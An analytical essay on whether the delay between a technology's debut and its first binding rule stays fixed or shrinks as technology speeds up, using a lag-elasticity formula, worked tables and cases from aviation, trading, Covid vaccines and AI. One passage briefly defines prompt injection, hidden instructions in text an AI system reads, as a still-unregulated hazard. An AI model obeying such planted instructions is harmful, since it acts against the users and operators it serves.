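# Whether governance lags follow the pace of technology or fixed institutional time

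## How a governance lag is measured and what the question asks

Governments usually write rules for a dangerous technology some years after it first works. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but the United States had no federal law on air safety until the Air Commerce Act of May 1926, 23 years later. Crashes were frequent in between, first at flying exhibitions and then among the barnstorming stunt pilots of the 1920s. Britain brought in rules in 1920 and the Soviet Union in 1921, according to a reader's comment on *regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*, a set of forum notes that estimates the length of such delays.

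The delay may be roughly constant because legislatures and agencies need about the same number of years to act whether a technology matures in five years or twenty. Or it may be shorter when a technology matures sooner, because the accidents, sales and headlines that prompt action also come sooner.

The answer bears on a common worry about AI. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, argue that AI could speed up science in general, which would make it even harder for governments to keep up with new technologies. One of their examples is biotechnology, where faster progress could let people with little expertise make dangerous pathogens from readily available materials. The worry is well founded if lawmakers keep working at their current pace. If they speed up as much as research does, rules will arrive at the same stage of a technology's development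 as before, only sooner.

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that law changes more slowly than the technologies it governs. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology outrunning governance and regulation. Clarke and Whittlestone give several reasons for it. Developers know more than regulators do, technology companies can outbid governments for talent, and interest groups lobby to protect arrangements that benefit them. Regulators would also have to foresee a technology's effects while it is still easy to steer, because it is much harder to steer by the time those effects are known. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. These are good reasons to expect a lag, but they don't establish whether a 15-year lag would still last 15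 years if the technology matured in a fifth of the time.

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn named the delay between a change in one part of society and the adjustment of another "cultural lag". His main example, retold in Howard Community College's *Sources of Social Change*, was the factory accident. Machines made work far more dangerous after the American Civil War, while the old law of negligence left injured workers without adequate compensation. Ogburn put the lag at about half a century, from 1850–70 to about 1915. The later date is fairly firm, since most industrial states passed compensation laws within a few years of one another. The earlier date depended on his judgment of when such laws had become necessary, which he inferred from coal output, railway mileage and employment because no statistics of early accidents existed. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts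 how critics attacked the whole concept as subjective. Using dates that anyone can look up makes the measurement less subjective, but doesn't solve the problem entirely.

### Three dates

The scheme used here rests on three dates for each technology and each jurisdiction:

- T0, the first public demonstration of the technology.
- T1, the first formal acknowledgement of the hazard by a government, for example in an official inquiry or a proposed bill.
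- T2, the entry into force of the first binding rule aimed at that hazard.

The governance lag (T2 − T0) is the sum of the recognition lag (T1 − T0) and the response lag (T2 − T1). For American aviation, one could date T1 to the board that President Calvin Coolidge appointed to look into air safety, which favoured federal regulation in its report. Coolidge took office only in August 1923, so on that reading the recognition lag was at least 20 of the 23 years and the response lag was less than three. Using an earlier official warning as T1 would shorten the recognition lag and lengthen the response lag by the same amount.

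A lag can also be negative. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the proposal covered ChatGPT's hazards, ChatGPT's recognition lag in the EU is minus 19 months. The whole governance lag is negative when the binding rule comes before the demonstration.

A binding rule is a statute, regulation or treaty in force, or a funding condition that its recipients must obey. Guidelines, codes and voluntary pledges are soft law, which sets expectations without legal force and does not end the lag. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper on AI systems with robotic bodies, divides the delay into the time until officials can see what firms are deploying, the time until institutions respond, and the time until help reaches the affected workers or regions. Liu also does not count public statements or preliminary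 consultations as ending the lag, but does count the opening of a formal regulatory review. Under the definitions in this report, such a review is at most evidence of recognition. Liu's method can therefore give a shorter lag for the same history, so figures from the two methods should not be combined.

"Regulatory lag" has other meanings in economics, where much of the research concerns heavily regulated industries such as insurance and utilities. The *regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes* cite a 1979 study of car insurance, where regulators held up the industry: price changes took 11 months in unregulated American states and 21 months in regulated ones. The notes use "regulatory delay" when such a hold-up keeps a feasible technology off the market, and "lag" when the technology is already usable but the rule is missing.

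On the technology's side, the quantity to measure is maturation time, the years from first demonstration to the point where the technology can cause serious harm in ordinary use. This differs from the time a technology takes to become common, which hardly matters for a hazard like an engineered pathogen because a few users are enough to cause serious harm. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the economists Comin and Mestieri, who found an average adoption lag of 44 years across technologies and countries, but adds that their basket of technologies may not be representative. Comin and Mestieri also found that inventions now reach a second country sooner than they used to, while the time they take to spread widely within a country may have grown. Whether technology is speeding up can therefore depend on which of these times is measured.

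The two main measures compare the governance lag with the maturation time. The exposure gap is the governance lag minus the maturation time, or the number of years in which people can use the technology to do serious harm before a binding rule applies. A negative value means that the rule came early. The relative gap is the governance lag divided by the maturation time, so a value above 1 means that the rule came late.

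These measures of lag don't assess whether a rule is good, so a legislature could eliminate its lag by passing bad laws quickly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes technology law as part of a recurring social cycle of marvel, fear and regulation, and finds many legal responses panicked and prone to overreach. Marchant warned against locking in statutes for 20 years for a technology that nobody yet understands.

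### The two hypotheses as one formula

Suppose a technology would have matured in M0 years and received its first binding rule after L0 years. Now let it mature s times faster, where s is the speed-up factor. The new maturation time is

M = M0 / s

and the new governance lag is

L = L0 × s^(−b)

where b is the elasticity of the lag, a number for how strongly the lag responds to technical speed. Dividing the second line by the first gives the relative gap:

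L / M = (L0 / M0) × s^(1−b)

With b = 0, the factor s^(−b) equals 1 and the lag stays at L0 however fast the technology moves. Under this fixed lag, the relative gap grows by a factor of s. With b = 1, the lag shrinks to L0 / s, as the maturation time does, and the relative gap does not change. This is the proportional lag. The value of b can also fall between 0 and 1 or outside that range. It would be negative if faster change confused legislators and slowed them down, and above 1 if it alarmed them into acting disproportionately fast.

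Take invented numbers: a technology that matures in 20 years and gets its rule after 15, then the same technology developed five times faster.

| Case | Maturation time | Governance lag | Exposure gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 20 years | 15 years | −5 years (rule early) | 0.75 |
| s = 5, fixed lag (b = 0) | 4 years | 15 years | 11 years | 3.75 |
| s = 5, halfway (b = 0.5) | 4 years | 6.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.68 |
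| s = 5, proportional lag (b = 1) | 4 years | 3 years | −1 year (rule early) | 0.75 |

With a fixed lag, a rule that was 5 years early becomes 11 years late. With a proportional lag, the rule is still early, but by only 1 year. In the halfway row, the legislature more than halves its lag but is still late. To be just in time at s = 5, it would need an elasticity of about 0.82. In general, this break-even elasticity is 1 + ln(L0 / M0) / ln(s), which with the same starting numbers gives about 0.58 for a doubling of speed and 0.88 for a tenfold increase. The lag therefore has to be closer to proportional at larger speed-ups for the rule to arrive on time.

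The exposure gap can also change while the relative gap stays the same. Suppose the technology takes 20 years to mature and the rule arrives after 30. If the technology matures five times faster and the lag shrinks in proportion, the relative gap stays at 1.5 but the exposure gap falls from 10 years to 2. Whether this reduces the danger depends on how often people attempt misuse. If the number of attempts per year stays the same, the 2-year gap carries a fifth of the danger of the 10-year gap. If attempts also become five times as frequent, the danger is the same, so a proportional lag does not guarantee an improvement.

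The formula works only for positive lags, because no speed-up factor can turn a positive lag into a negative one. It also uses a single elasticity for recognition and response, though their elasticities may well differ.

Nobody can run the same technology at two speeds, so estimating b means comparing technologies that matured at different speeds. If the formula holds across them, the lag varies as M^b, so b is the slope of the logarithm of the lag against the logarithm of the maturation time. Suppose one technology matured in 20 years with a lag of 15 years, and another matured in 10 years with a lag of 12. Then b is ln(15/12) / ln(20/10), or about 0.32, which is closer to a fixed lag than to a proportional one. But the two technologies will differ in other ways too. One may have killed people more visibly, had a stronger lobby, or fallen under existing laws, and a handful of cases is too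 few to separate these influences from the effect of speed.

### Two traps

A sample of lags collected by starting from famous statutes includes only technologies that have received a rule, so its average lag is too short. The trend is distorted even more. If every technology got its rule after somewhere between 2 and 30 years, with no change over time, an observer in 2026 could find completed lags of up to 30 years among technologies first shown in 1990, but none above 6 years among those first shown in 2020. Lags would appear to shrink when nothing had changed. If the newer technologies also matured faster, this artefact would look just like evidence for a proportional lag.

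The remedy is to keep technologies without rules in the sample and enter each lag as "at least so many years", which statisticians call right-censoring. One such case, from Wedd's *Quantifying the Governance Lag* (2026), is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Researchers documented it in September 2022, and by March 2026, on Wedd's account, no jurisdiction had enacted and enforced a law that specifically required developers to fix it before release. Its lag should be entered as "more than 40 months". This method still requires judgement, because a technology may have no rule for the good reason that its hazard faded. The *regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes* predicted this for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second.

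High-frequency trading also illustrates the other trap, which is that the result depends on which rule one counts. It became possible in 1998, according to the notes. In June 2010, after the "flash crash" that May, the US Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that made exchanges pause trading in a share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. Counting those rules gives a lag of 12 years. But the notes describe the Commission's early rule changes as doing little about the problem, and Congress had passed no law on it as of mid-2013, so a stricter count gives a lag of at least 15 years that was still running then. Computer hacking is similar. Hobbyists learned to trick the telephone network in the mid-1960s, Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the mid-1980s, and serious enforcement began only around 1990. The lag is about 20 or 25 years, depending on whether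 a seldom-enforced law counts as a rule.

The spread can be far wider, as in aviation, where the lag is 23 years if measured from the Wright brothers to the Air Commerce Act, but about four and a half months in Wedd's table, which counts from the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 to the aircraft's worldwide grounding in March 2019. Both figures are correct, but regulators had held the power to order a grounding for decades, so Wedd's figure measures how fast an existing authority can act, not how long a government takes to create one. The table also puts the lag for American financial reform after the collapse of Lehman Brothers at 22 months if the count ends when the Dodd-Frank Act was enacted, and at 82 months if it ends when the act's rules took effect.

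A broad statute can also make governance lags appear to shrink. If a law in force from 2020 covers three technologies first shown in 2000, 2010 and 2018, their lags are 20, 10 and 2 years, even though the legislature acted only once. The safest convention is to measure each lag to the first binding rule aimed at the particular hazard, name the jurisdiction, and note where several lags end with the same law.

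As of October 2026, no peer-reviewed study appears to have compared governance lags across technologies by one consistent method. According to the 2013 notes, few researchers had compiled such data, and the attempts since then have not supplied what is missing. Liu sets out what one would have to measure for a single technology. Wedd compares industries, but in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, from a group that sells related services. The index proposed there adds the times from documentation to guideline, guideline to statute, and statute to enforcement, so it equals the total time from documentation to enforcement. Its formula starts when a failure is documented, while the aviation figure starts at the accident. For now, estimates of b have to come from individual histories and from records of how long rule-making takes.

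## The view that governance takes a fixed number of years

The simplest reason to expect an elasticity near 0 is that faster research does not make voters, ministers or judges decide faster. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, and Fin Moorhouse give the fullest version of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect that once AI can replace human researchers, it will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, a speed-up factor of more than 10.

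### A century of events in ten years

One thought experiment compresses everything people invented, discovered or thought up between 1925 and 2025 into the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Governments set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months.

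If the Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 standoff over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, had lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine whose captain wrongly believed that war had begun, would have had less than an hour to talk him out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the negotiations and later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier course of action.

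MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but people and institutions speed up less or not at all. If everything sped up tenfold, they note, history would run the same course, only faster. Under asymmetric acceleration, people slow down relative to technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which the technology of 1925–2025 still takes a century to arrive but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a long waking day. People would have less time to understand each development and would feel more pressure to act quickly, so serious mistakes would become more likely.

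In the formula's terms, uniform acceleration means b = 1, and asymmetric acceleration means only that b is below 1. In the paper's cautious wording, institutional schedules "could drag behind" and decisions "would not always keep pace". MacAskill said more categorically in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that human decision-making and institutions don't speed up, and only this version amounts to a fixed lag.

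The missile crisis is also an awkward example of a fixed lag. In the compressed version, Kennedy still decides in time because the ultimatum gives him a deadline, but he probably decides worse. Legislators facing a fast-moving hazard could likewise pass a flawed rule on time, and the length of the governance lag would not reflect the rule's flaws.

### Why institutional time might be rigid

Making a binding rule involves several steps that take time for reasons unrelated to the technology.

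| Step | Why it takes time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Elections and terms of office | Leaders serve for years, and replacing one takes months or longer | Early elections, where the constitution allows them |
| Parliamentary calendar | A session has room for few bills, and in the US unfinished bills lapse every two years | Emergency sessions, fast-track procedures |
| Notice periods | The law sets a minimum number of days | Exceptions for emergencies |
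| Consultation | Outsiders need time to read and answer a draft, and officials to read the answers | Shorter comment periods, or comments after the rule takes effect |
| Court review | Both sides prepare arguments, and the losing side can appeal | Expedited hearings, specialised courts |
| Treaty negotiation and ratification | Governments must agree on a text, and then each must approve it at home | A low number of ratifications needed for entry into force |
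| Learning and bargaining | Officials must understand the technology, and opponents must find terms they can all accept | Training in advance, better advice |

Lawmakers set the notice periods and calendars, so they can change them. Learning and bargaining are harder to speed up because they depend on how fast people think and come to trust each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts most weight on learning and bargaining. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligent AI would necessarily speed this up much. Leaders would also enter a period of rapid change with the knowledge and beliefs they already had. Societies often learn by trying an institution and correcting it over decades, which is too slow if the technology changes completely within a few years.

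Longer working hours would not help much. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether Congress could sit around the clock, with members working in shifts. MacAskill thought this would probably fall far short of what was needed, and agreed that Congress would probably take too long to adopt such a scheme. Even if it did adopt one, three eight-hour shifts would only triple a normal working day, and no individual member would learn any faster.

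### The 15-day notice

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate rigid schedules with a case from the Covid-19 pandemic. In December 2020 an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to discuss emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. In a footnote, they suggest that the delay was "possibly because" the FDA has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

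The official record doesn't support this view, because agencies can shorten the notice they must give before advisory committee meetings. The FDA published its *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2020) on 27 November, 13 days before the meeting on 10 December. The agency explained that the application had arrived too recently to give the full 15 days' notice and that the pandemic called for a prompt discussion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023), agencies may give shorter notice in "exceptional circumstances" if they publish their reasons, and the president can also shorten the period for national security. OSHA's *Notice of meetings* (1983), which covers advisory committees on workplace safety, requires 15 days' notice but allows less in an emergency.

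The notice period doesn't account for the whole wait either. Pfizer and BioNTech applied on 20 November, according to the FDA briefing document quoted in beSpacific's *FDA Briefing Document Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020). If the FDA had published its notice that day and waited the full 15 days, the committee could have met on 5 December. The agency presumably needed the rest of the time to review the data.

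A defender of the fixed lag could fairly reply that even in the middle of a pandemic the FDA cut only two of the 15 days. But if the review took up the time, the agency had little reason to cut more. The case is also about letting a useful product onto the market, so it shows how far official timetables change in an emergency but is not direct evidence of how long it takes to make rules against a hazard.

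### Slowing institutions

Gary Marchant made a stronger claim in 2011, that legal institutions were slowing down while technology accelerated. He argued that legislatures deal with only a few of the issues in front of them, choose those more by headlines than by importance, and often need a crisis to act. They may then leave a law unchanged for decades. In 1958, for example, Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, which made the ban unworkable, but Congress did not update it until 1996.

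According to Marchant, agencies have to produce more and more analysis before they can issue a rule, partly so that it will survive a challenge in court. Legal scholars call this "ossification". Courts are slow partly by design, because following precedent keeps the law predictable. In 2001, the appeal judges in the Microsoft antitrust case had to rule on conduct that was six years old, which they noted was a long time in the computer industry.

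A law can also fail because lawmakers assumed that nothing would change. In 1990 Congress set duties for American states that grew stricter the further a state exceeded the existing limit for ozone pollution. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the scale of duties no longer matched the limit, and years of litigation and revision followed.

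These examples are good evidence that law is often slow, but weaker evidence about the elasticity. The additive and ozone cases concern updates to existing rules, whereas the governance lag ends with the first binding rule. If extra paperwork now delays agencies, it delays them for slow technologies as well as fast ones. That would lengthen every lag from one decade to the next without showing how lags respond to technical speed. One of Marchant's causes does depend on the technology, since he argues that complex technologies draw more interested parties into rule-making. If technologies that mature quickly also tend to be more complex, b could even be negative.

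Marchant's evidence that technology is accelerating has a similar limitation. It consists largely of growth in performance and volume, such as a 100,000-fold fall in the cost of DNA sequencing over a decade and a rise in the GenBank database from 606 sequences in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009. Cheaper sequencing may well bring a hazard closer, but these figures don't measure maturation time. Marchant acknowledged that scholars disagree about how far rule-making has slowed. He also thought that some delay is useful and that regulating nanotechnology in 2011 would have been premature.

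### Months against years

For AI, the argument usually compares months of technical progress with years of lawmaking. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Rules can therefore be out of date by the time they take effect. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, which these thresholds do not count.

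The comparison doesn't settle the value of b. If AI had improved half as fast, a major AI law that takes four years might have taken eight, or it might still have taken four. Monthly progress in capabilities is also different from maturation time, since a model can improve every month for years before it makes a particular hazard serious.

Bengio and colleagues also describe a delay that comes before any legislation. Evidence about new risks emerges slowly, so policymakers must either act on weak evidence, and perhaps adopt ineffective or harmful rules, or wait while people are exposed. This could make part of the recognition lag fixed too. If a chemical causes cancer 20 years after exposure, the first cases will take about 20 years to appear, however quickly a company developed the chemical. If the harm is immediate, though, faster adoption should produce evidence sooner.

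### A floor under the lag

The rigid steps establish that the governance lag has a minimum length. They do not establish that the whole lag is constant. Suppose that F years of the lag cannot be shortened and that the remaining V years shrink in proportion as the technology speeds up. The lag is then

L = F + V / s

In the earlier example, a technology matures in 20 years and gets its rule after 15. We now assume that 3 of those 15 years are rigid. The last column gives the value of b that the simple formula from the previous section would need to produce the same lag.

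| Speed-up factor | Maturation time | Governance lag | Exposure gap | Equivalent b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 15 years | −5 years | – |
| 2 | 10 years | 9 years | −1 year | 0.74 |
| 5 | 4 years | 5.4 years | 1.4 years | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2 years | 4.2 years | 2.2 years | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.2 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 0.34 |

At a tenfold speed-up, the rule comes 2.2 years late, but it would come 13 years late if none of the 15 years could be shortened. The two views therefore lead to very different forecasts, even though some steps cannot be hurried under either.

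The floor still matters a great deal at high speeds. In this example the rule is on time only up to a speed-up of about 2.7, and beyond that the exposure gap grows towards 3 years. The equivalent b also falls as the speed-up rises, so a study of past technologies whose speeds differed by a factor of two could find lags that look nearly proportional, but this would be weak evidence about a tenfold acceleration.

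The size of F is an empirical question, but the steps that seem most rigid, such as notice, consultation and ratification, mostly come after a government has recognised the hazard. In American aviation, if Coolidge's board marks the point of recognition, these steps took less than three of the 23 years. No procedural timetable prevented Congress from opening an inquiry into air safety in 1910. For the whole lag to be fixed, recognition would also have to take a constant time, and the existence of fixed procedural steps is no reason to expect that.

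### What MacAskill and Moorhouse concede

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI could speed up governance too. They write that superintelligent advisers might help decision-makers significantly, though human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the pace. They expect governments to be slower than companies to use such advice because of procurement rules, privacy concerns and officials' distrust, and they want governments to start removing these obstacles now. Part of the lag therefore depends on policy rather than on fixed features of institutions.

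They also don't expect all technologies to speed up equally. Mathematics and computational biology could advance very quickly, while drug development would still depend on slow experiments. MacAskill added in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI might invent thousands of new drugs, each of which would still need human trials and regulatory approval. Existing law can therefore limit some technologies to the pace of regulatory review. This offers less protection against engineered pathogens, since someone making a weapon would not wait for approval.

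The paper claims that rapid progress would bring distinctive problems because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, but not that it would be worse overall than normal progress. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he personally expects the pace to be too fast and recommends slowing it. Among other measures, the paper suggests mandatory safety tests before AI systems are released. Such measures would reduce s without changing the lag. MacAskill also thought that public dislike of rapid change might slow progress through many small restrictions, without a general moratorium, but that the pressure to go faster would keep building.

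Their other main remedy is to start early. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate however fast technology moves, governments can still have it in time by beginning ten years before they need it. They could also agree on rules that take effect only after a defined event, such as the start of an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration driven by AI. Starting early works only for hazards that someone has foreseen. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that even a person trying hard in 1925 could not have predicted many of the most important developments in their compressed decade.

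## The view that rules keep step with the technology

The governance lag would be proportional if governments responded to stages in a technology's development, such as its first serious accident or its millionth user, however soon those came. Few writers defend this view outright. The closest is a 2018 post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes government control of the internet. The post argues that technology cannot outpace society's ability to adapt, because that ability limits how fast innovation can go. It cites the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote that society's ability to adapt is the main limit on how fast people adopt new technologies. Hanson was writing about adoption, though, and a technology can become dangerous before many people use it. People also adapt in many ways without passing laws. The rest of the case for a proportional lag comes from arguments made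 for other purposes.

### Demand for rules

Governments are more likely to act when there is evidence of harm, industry wants common standards, and voters feel affected. A technology that matures sooner should produce all three conditions sooner.

How much sooner legislators act depends on what they respond to. Suppose a new vehicle kills one in 1,000 of its users each year, and the number of users grows by 1,000 a year. After ten years, it is killing ten people a year and has killed 50 in total. Now suppose the vehicle spreads four times faster. If legislators act once deaths reach ten a year, they act after two and a half years, and the lag is proportional. But only 12 or 13 people have died by then. If legislators act once 50 people have died, they act after five years, so the lag has only halved and b is 0.5. With steeper growth in users, b would be closer to 1, but total deaths would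 still take longer to reach the threshold than a proportional lag allows.

Legislators also need to know what caused the harm. The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares transport with social media. A crash is fairly easy to trace to a faulty product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act on them. The disagreement has persisted even though social media grew fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) notes that Instagram reached a million users in two and a half months in 2010.

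Companies sometimes ask for regulation, as American aviation firms did in the 1920s. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, explains such requests as attempts to reduce legal risk. He gives the example of Meta, which supports a federal law on children's apps because complying with one law is easier than dealing with a series of state laws and lawsuits. Such support could bring a national rule sooner, but this motive applies only after states or courts have acted, so it doesn't explain the first rule. Established firms may also favor rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Bluesky, a smaller platform, stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, according to *Law Proofing the Future*, by the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson.

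A large industry can also resist regulation. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the Collingridge dilemma, in which evidence comes too late for easy control, may be most apparent in AI. When a technology spreads quickly, evidence arrives sooner, but so do companies and customers with something to lose from regulation.

Voters' fears seem to reach legislators quickly. Dickinson, who thinks legislators respond to such fears too readily, cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills in the 2023–24 Congress. Narayanan and Kapoor report that state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them. Most of these bills showed no more than that legislators had recognized the issue. Demand for rules could therefore shorten the recognition lag roughly in proportion as technology speeds up. It gives much less reason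 to expect the consultations, negotiations and court cases that follow to shorten by the same factor.

### Waiting on purpose

A government may also recognise a hazard and decide to wait. Rinehart compares this to holding a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that puts off building a factory can learn more about the market before spending money it cannot get back. The Technology Liberation Front post makes the same comparison, drawing on the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who find that most investment decisions are hard to reverse, have an uncertain payoff, and can be postponed. The post argues that regulation shares these features because governments rarely repeal rules, cannot be sure of their benefits, and have some choice about when to act.

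An example with invented numbers shows why it can be better to wait before regulating. A technology has a 50% chance of being harmful, in which case it will do 20 units of harm a year for five years, or 100 in all. A rule would prevent any harm still to come. It would cost 40 units even if the technology is harmless, and repealing it would not recover the cost. After one year, the evidence will show whether the technology is harmful.

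| Choice | Net benefit if harmful | Net benefit if harmless | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate at once | 100 − 40 = 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then regulate only if harmful | 80 − 40 = 40 | 0 | 20 |

Regulating at once is worthwhile, but waiting is worth twice as much because it avoids a 50% chance of paying for a useless rule.

Suppose the technology develops five times faster, so that the same 100 units of harm occur within one year. If the evidence still takes a year, waiting is worth nothing because no harm is left to prevent, and the legislature should regulate at once. If the evidence also comes five times faster, it arrives after about ten weeks, when only 20 units of harm have occurred, and waiting is again worth 20. The best lag therefore shrinks in proportion to the technology's speedup only if officials learn faster by the same factor. If they don't, the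 legislature should cut its wait by more than that factor, in this case to nothing.

The option-value argument is about when governments should act, so it predicts actual lags only if governments follow it. Often they do not weigh the options. In American aviation, for example, most of the lag may have passed before the federal government formally acknowledged the hazard.

The argument is also weaker for sudden disasters. In the example, waiting is better only if fewer than 40 of the 100 units of harm would occur during the wait. An engineered pathogen could do most of its harm in one release, before officials had learned much from smaller incidents.

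Writers also differ on whether to slow the technology or delay its regulation. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model in which a regulator limits how far a technology may scale up while people learn whether it is safe. The model can also allow for harms that become harder to mitigate at larger scale, which is a second reason to go slowly. Rinehart wants the regulator to wait while the technology keeps growing. That also provides information, but the eventual rule may have to deal with a harder problem.

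*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, accepts that experts disagree about what AI will do and which rules would suit it, but warns that delay is also risky. LawAI, a legal research institute that also wants governments to keep their options open, assumes that such a powerful technology will inevitably need some government oversight. If so, governments need to keep open the option of regulating quickly later, which requires preparation now.

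### Laws that already apply

*Law Proofing the Future* makes a broader case for restraint. Dickinson thinks that courts can handle most new technologies by applying general law case by case, and that legislatures should rarely pass special statutes.

Dickinson's examples include false statements by chatbots, such as ChatGPT's statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. As he reads American defamation law, a company can be liable for such a statement, even though no human wrote it, if the statement results from a defective design or if the company keeps publishing it after learning that it is false. Likewise, the Federal Trade Commission can use a 1914 law that forbids deceptive business practices to act against websites that trick people into subscriptions.

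Self-driving cars are a harder case, because it may be impossible to say which part of the software or training data caused a crash. Dickinson replies that courts already have ways to handle missing proof. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), they can presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that normally happens only through carelessness. The doctrine helped plaintiffs who said their Toyotas had accelerated without warning, even though their expert could not identify a specific software fault. Courts could also hold manufacturers liable without proof of fault.

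General law doesn't end the governance lag as defined here, because nobody aimed it at the new hazard. Dickinson's examples show that a long lag may be harmless when older rules already cover the harm. They don't suggest that the lag shrinks as technology speeds up, and Dickinson doesn't want it to: "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". He argues that legislators cannot gather the scattered knowledge that a good detailed rule would need. For self-driving cars, this would include the state of local roads and how much risk each person will accept. People discover much of this only by trial and error, and legislators know even less when the technology changes fast.

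Case-by-case law works best for harms that are limited and that someone can pay for. A court can award damages to a defamed mayor, for example. A deliberate pandemic might have millions of victims, and the attacker could not compensate them. Criminal law would apply, but the threat of prison might not deter someone willing to start a pandemic.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument in *AI as Normal Technology* is that faster invention need not make a technology dangerous sooner. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from adoption by people and organisations, which is slower. They think benefits and risks arise mainly from use, so they expect gradual effects even if progress in methods could be "arbitrarily sped up".

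Much of their evidence concerns decisions with serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Organisations have good reason to be cautious. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which cannot help detect cases the doctor has missed.

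Adoption can be slow even where safety isn't the main concern. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little effect on measured productivity. The gains came only after factory owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work.

This argument is about s, the speed-up factor in the formula, and not about b. The earlier technology matures in 20 years and gets its rule after 15. If technical improvement accounts for 4 of those 20 years and adoption for 16, and AI makes the technical work ten times faster, maturation still takes 16.4 years, an overall speed-up of only 1.2. Even with a fixed lag, the rule would arrive 1.4 years before the technology matures. Slow adoption can therefore make a fixed lag harmless without making it proportional.

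People dispute how slow adoption is. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the company that makes Claude, states that 40% of American employees use AI at work, twice the share in 2023, and that AI reached adoption rates in two years that took the internet about five. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures count people who use AI only occasionally. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes another argument for fast adoption, that highly capable AI might learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. If so, past adoption rates would be a poor guide.

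Regulation is one reason adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act. Slow adoption in hospitals is therefore not good evidence that adoption will be slow in fields without a regulator.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that adoption could become too fast for regulators to intervene in time, though in early 2025 they had seen no example of this in high-stakes uses. They also consider slow regulation a problem even if adoption doesn't speed up. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. Self-improvement is one of the main ways discovery could speed up several-fold.

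### Hazards that need only one laboratory

Someone who wants to release an engineered pathogen may need only one laboratory with the right skills and materials, even if hospitals, factories and consumers adopt nothing new. If AI made that laboratory's work ten times faster, slow adoption elsewhere would provide no protection.

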